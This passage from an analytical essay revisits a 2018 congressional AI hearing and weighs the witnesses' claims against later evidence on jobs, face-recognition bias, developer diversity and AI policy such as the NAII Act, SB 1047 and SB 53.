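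Brockman told Lipinski that people overestimate how quickly new technologies bring change, and that the internet had both created and destroyed jobs. "AI will be no different," he said. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of AGI, which OpenAI defines as technology that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. His written statement asks what people will do as work becomes "an increasingly smaller part of one's life". Past technologies, including the internet, took over some tasks, but people remained better at others. AGI would leave far fewer such tasks, so past technologies are a much weaker guide to its effect on jobs.

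Li accepted that technology always changes the job market, but told Lipinski that this was "not a simple picture of replacement". Her essay states the principle of augmentation more strongly, saying that AI "must augment human capability, not replace it". One of the essay's own examples shows why the two are hard to separate. Li hopes that World Labs' software will let individual creators build worlds that previously required a professional production team, which would augment the creators but could also replace the team.

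### Evidence from clinics and payrolls

Hospitals now use ambient scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the clinical note. They are similar to the voice assistant Li proposed for nurses' notes, but the best trials so far have mostly tested them with doctors.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or their usual method for two months. Physicians using Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5 percent relative to the control group, while those using DAX Copilot showed no clear difference. Afshar and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being*. They gave a scribe to 66 practitioners, with groups starting at different times over 24 weeks, and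 found less burnout and about half an hour less documentation a day.

These are real benefits of the kind Li had in mind, though smaller than enthusiasm for the products might suggest. The trials don't establish whether doctors spend the saved time on patients. Some doctors used to employ human scribes, so software that augments a doctor may take over another person's whole job.

Breast cancer screening in Sweden is an even clearer example of AI both augmenting and replacing radiologists' work. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A randomized trial of about 106,000 women compared this practice with screening in which software scored each image for risk and most low-risk images went to only one radiologist. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5 percent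 of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. So AI made the radiologists more effective and also did much of the second reader's work. A country short of radiologists could use the time saved to screen more women or shorten waiting times, while a country with enough of them could hire fewer. *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Li making the general point that higher productivity "doesn't automatically translate into shared prosperity".

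Studies of the wider labor market appear to disagree. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their time on average. The researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

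*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. After adjusting for changes that affected whole firms, it reports a 13 percent relative decline in employment since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

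Both studies could be right, because an employer can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay or hours. The American study is observational, and higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring after the pandemic may explain part of the decline. But the losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and the researchers found no similar decline where people mainly use it to augment their work. Employment of young health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, kept growing, which is consistent with Li's argument about nursing.

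## Diversity, bias and the role of government

After the hearing, Jacky Rosen asked all four witnesses in writing whether the shortage of women and minorities in fields like computer science could contribute to biased AI. According to the House Science Committee record, Brockman answered "Yes", saying that AI reflects the environment in which people create it. Li agreed, and had gone further in her spoken statement, saying that a lack of diversity among developers would be among the "primary causes" of bias.

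Carbonell disagreed. He thought underrepresentation was "not the central problem", because bias comes from the training data and not directly from a researcher's gender or race. A system trained only on crime reports might conclude that most activities are criminal, no matter who built it. But he thought researchers' backgrounds affect which problems they study. Problems that matter to minorities may go unexamined if there are few minority researchers, which he called "a real bias".

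Persons replied that the GAO had not looked at the question for AI. He offered a more general finding that diverse groups make better decisions, but the paper in his footnote is titled "Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students", which is a different subject.

Bias could therefore come from the data, the people who write the code, or the choice of what to build and test. These sources overlap, since people also choose the data. Li mostly addressed that overlap in her written answer to Rosen. She wanted more diversity among the people who organize data.

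### Gender Shades

As evidence, Li cited a "recent study" of face-recognition software without naming the study. It was almost certainly *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The researchers collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type, and the researchers then checked how often each product mistook a man for a woman or the reverse.

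| Share misclassified | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% |

Li's summary was roughly right, but the products classified people by gender rather than identifying individuals. The study also compared skin types rather than races, and Face++ was marginally more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

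The photographs from African parliaments were generally of lower quality, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and skin types varied widely. They found the same pattern there, with Microsoft's product misclassifying 23.8 percent of darker women and making no mistakes on anyone else.

None of the companies disclosed its training data, so the study could not establish the cause. Some indirect evidence supports Carbonell's explanation. Lighter-skinned people made up 80 and 86 percent of two existing collections of faces that researchers used to test such software, and darker women made up only 4.4 percent of one of them. If the companies trained on similar collections, their software had few examples of darker women to learn from. Face++, whose company is headquartered in China, also did about as badly on darker women as IBM did, which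 makes it hard to blame white developers in particular.

The origin of Buolamwini's research supports Carbonell's other point, about the choice of problem. Buolamwini, who is Black, began the work after face-detection software at MIT failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. A developer whose face the software always found would have had less reason to look for the fault.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women. The three companies' workforces probably changed little in seven months, so they could fix most of the problem with the staff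 they had once an audit had measured it and publicly named them.

### An experiment on programmers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the best direct test of the disagreement, a field experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's math scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers then tested each program on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew.

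The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

- One group received training data with realistic gaps in who had been sampled.
- Another received data without those gaps.
- A third received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last received the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for the gaps.

To test for gender bias, the researchers also ran pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

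Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. The guide helped the engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice and wrote worse programs than those who got only the reminder.

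Averaging predictions across genders also made them more accurate. Two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, while the mistakes of a man's and a woman's program were less alike. If two programs' errors each have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance if the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) but doesn't reduce it if they are identical (ρ = 1). But a more accurate program can still treat one group worse than another.

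I think this counts heavily against Li's claim that the makeup of development teams is a primary cause of bias, at least when "developing" means writing the code. It is weaker evidence against what she told Rosen. The researchers gave the engineers their data and their problem, so the engineers had no chance to notice that a group was missing from the data, or to ask whether employers should be predicting math scores at all. Only about 5 percent of the engineers, around 20 people, were Black or Latino, which is too few to detect a modest difference. Cowgill and colleagues warned that many of their results might be specific to the setting.

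### Face recognition since then

Government tests have covered identifying people, the task Li named. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in December 2019 that demographic differences varied a lot between algorithms. In searches of a database of 1.6 million mugshots, some algorithms produced many more false matches for certain groups, but others did not. NIST found that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, so developers don't necessarily have to give up accuracy to get fairness.

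NIST's *FRTE Demographics* still tracks how error rates vary by age, sex and race, in a summary table last updated in March 2025. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (2026) reports that demographic gaps are shrinking among the newest algorithms for a related task, estimating someone's age from a photo.

More accurate face recognition algorithms have not put an end to wrongful arrests. As of March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States were tied to false matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant. A more accurate algorithm might have prevented her arrest, but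 an officer could also have prevented it by comparing her with the footage.

The drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl whom they searched. Federal regulators found more false matches in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. The case supports Li's broader argument, that developers must consider what a system does to people once it is in use, more than it supports her claim about who writes the code.

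### Who works in AI

Progress on representation has been slow. The World Economic Forum's 2023 gender gap report put women at about 30 percent of the AI workforce, roughly four percentage points more than in 2016. Li's "doomsday scenario" was that the field would still lack diversity after 20 years, in 2038. If women's share kept growing at the same pace, it would still be below 40 percent by then. Some universities have done much better, and Carbonell wrote in 2018 that Carnegie Mellon was close to gender parity among its computer science undergraduates.

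AI4ALL was small when Li testified. She told Comstock that it had just over 100 alumni, who had reached about 1,400 other young people through outreach. In her written statement, she said that 91 percent of graduates felt confident they would pursue a career in the field. That is encouraging, but students who apply to an AI summer camp are probably already interested in AI, and Li gave no figures for similar students who did not attend. AI4ALL has since shifted much of its effort to undergraduates through Ignite, a program that prepares them for jobs in AI.

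Persons pointed out that the federal body that coordinates science education programs had not reported how many people from underrepresented groups took part, although the law required it to. Without those figures, Congress could not tell whether the programs were reaching the students Li was worried about.

### What the witnesses wanted from government

All four witnesses wanted the government to support AI research, but their other priorities differed. Li also wanted officials in all three branches to understand AI much better.

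Brockman wanted governments to start by measuring AI progress. He told McNerney that this would not require a new agency, and that he was encouraged by talk of giving NIST the task. He thought measurement would also help countries coordinate, because each government would have a team with good reason to discuss common standards with its foreign counterparts. He warned Tonko that universities were falling behind. OpenAI's Dota 2 system had needed a cluster of around 10,000 machines, and he did not see how an academic lab could get access to a similar one. He said there "needs to be some story" for how they could, but did not propose a way to do it.

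**Persons** passed on suggestions from the GAO's experts, who wanted companies and agencies to share data in a protected "safe space", as airlines had done with safety data. They also wanted standards for explainability, which Li had called interpretability. They favored regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try new products on a small scale under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed, so that both can find problems before the products spread. One expert added that regulators should compare AI with how well people do the job now, because requiring perfection would block useful systems.

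Carbonell had the most detailed plan. His top recommendation was more money for the agencies that had supported AI since its early days, such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. He also proposed a long-lived national AI center for projects too big for ordinary grants. To pay for training more Americans, he suggested expanding the H-1B program, the main visa program for skilled foreign workers, and charging companies about $30,000 per visa. With 100,000 new visas a year, the fees would raise $3 billion, enough for 30,000 scholarships of $100,000 each.

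Part of Carbonell's idea has since come about. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions, but he did so to restrict the program, and the money was not for scholarships.

### From hearings to law

The committee held another hearing on AI exactly a year later, on 26 June 2019, this time about its effect on society. The witnesses included Buolamwini and OpenAI's Jack Clark. *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*, by COSSA, an association of social science organizations, reports that speakers repeatedly named social science as an area needing more research, which was close to what Li had asked for. COSSA also expected the committee to start work on bipartisan legislation for a national AI strategy.

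Eddie Bernice Johnson, by then the committee's chair, introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act in March 2020 with its senior Republican, Frank Lucas. It became law at the start of 2021 as part of the annual defense bill. Many people had been asking for such measures, so the overlap with the 2018 testimony doesn't show that the witnesses caused them, but it is considerable:

- The law authorized a network of AI research institutes, which NSF had begun to fund in 2020. Carbonell had wanted a single center, but the institutes share his aim of sustained collaboration between large groups.
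- It told NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks. The result, published in 2023, covers explainability and harmful bias, but companies can ignore it.
- It created a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics the computing power and data that Brockman said they lacked.

Brockman's request for measurement took longer to meet. In November 2023 the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models. A year later the institute hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies, much as Brockman had hoped. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused it more on competitiveness and national security. Sandboxes have advanced mainly in the states, starting with a Utah program in 2024.

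### Li's later policy work

Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy launched Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2019. It brings together researchers from different departments, as she had urged universities to do, and since 2022 it has run training camps on AI for congressional staff. The camps respond to the lack of knowledge she had complained about, though they reach only one of the three branches of government.

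She also served on the task force for the National AI Research Resource. In a 2024 interview with Issues in Science and Technology, she argued that the resource would help the public sector make discoveries, train people and evaluate AI on the public's behalf. She said most people don't know how ibuprofen works but trust it because public and private researchers have studied it and set standards for its use. Her institute was comparing language models for a similar purpose, but was "so resource-limited" that it could not do the job as well as it wanted.

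A company has an interest in how its own product scores. An outside evaluator can correct for that, but only if it has enough computing power to run the tests. This is a better argument for public research than the one Li gave in 2018, when she said only that such research could provide a transparent and ethical foundation.

The task force's final plan, in January 2023, called for $2.6 billion over six years. Li testified again that September. *Fei-Fei Li's Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security* (2023) asks for strong public investment in AI research, protections for privacy and fairness, and transparency in how the government buys AI. NSF started a pilot of the research resource in January 2024. The Create AI Act, a bill to establish the resource at full scale, was before Congress when Li gave her interview, and supporters had to reintroduce it in 2025.

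Her most influential policy work may have been in California. In 2024 she publicly opposed SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. She argued that it would hurt universities, small companies and developers who share their models openly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a report on what to do instead.

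Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check their claims, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents. That September, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers and set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but it does not require outside audits. In 2018 Li had mostly hoped that companies would adopt responsible policies, so a report calling for legal duties was a real change.

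### Who owns AI now

Private ownership of AI has grown since Li warned that the technology was too important for private interests to own alone. Researchers working with Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies held about 80 percent of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers, up from 40 percent in 2019. The AI Index, a Stanford project that Brockman recommended to the subcommittees as a way to measure progress, found that companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024.

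Public spending on the scale proposed so far won't reverse this. The $2.6 billion plan averages about $430 million a year, less than the $600 million that Lamar Smith had called inadequate for the Pentagon alone in 2016. The plan could still pay for evaluation, safety research and scientific uses of AI, which usually need far less computing power than training the largest models.

OpenAI has moved in the other direction. It was a nonprofit when Brockman told Esty that the technology "belongs to everyone". In October 2025 it finished converting its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation. The original nonprofit kept control of the board but held only about a quarter of the shares.

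Li now runs a company, World Labs. This is consistent with her warning, because she objected to private interests owning AI "alone". But the company's investors include Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against SB 1047, so she had a financial connection to one side when she opposed the bill. Her objections still fit what she had been saying about universities since 2018. Carbonell had warned the subcommittees that industry was hiring away the professors who should be training the next generation, and said he didn't know how to change their incentives. Li herself was still a professor at Stanford when she founded World Labs.
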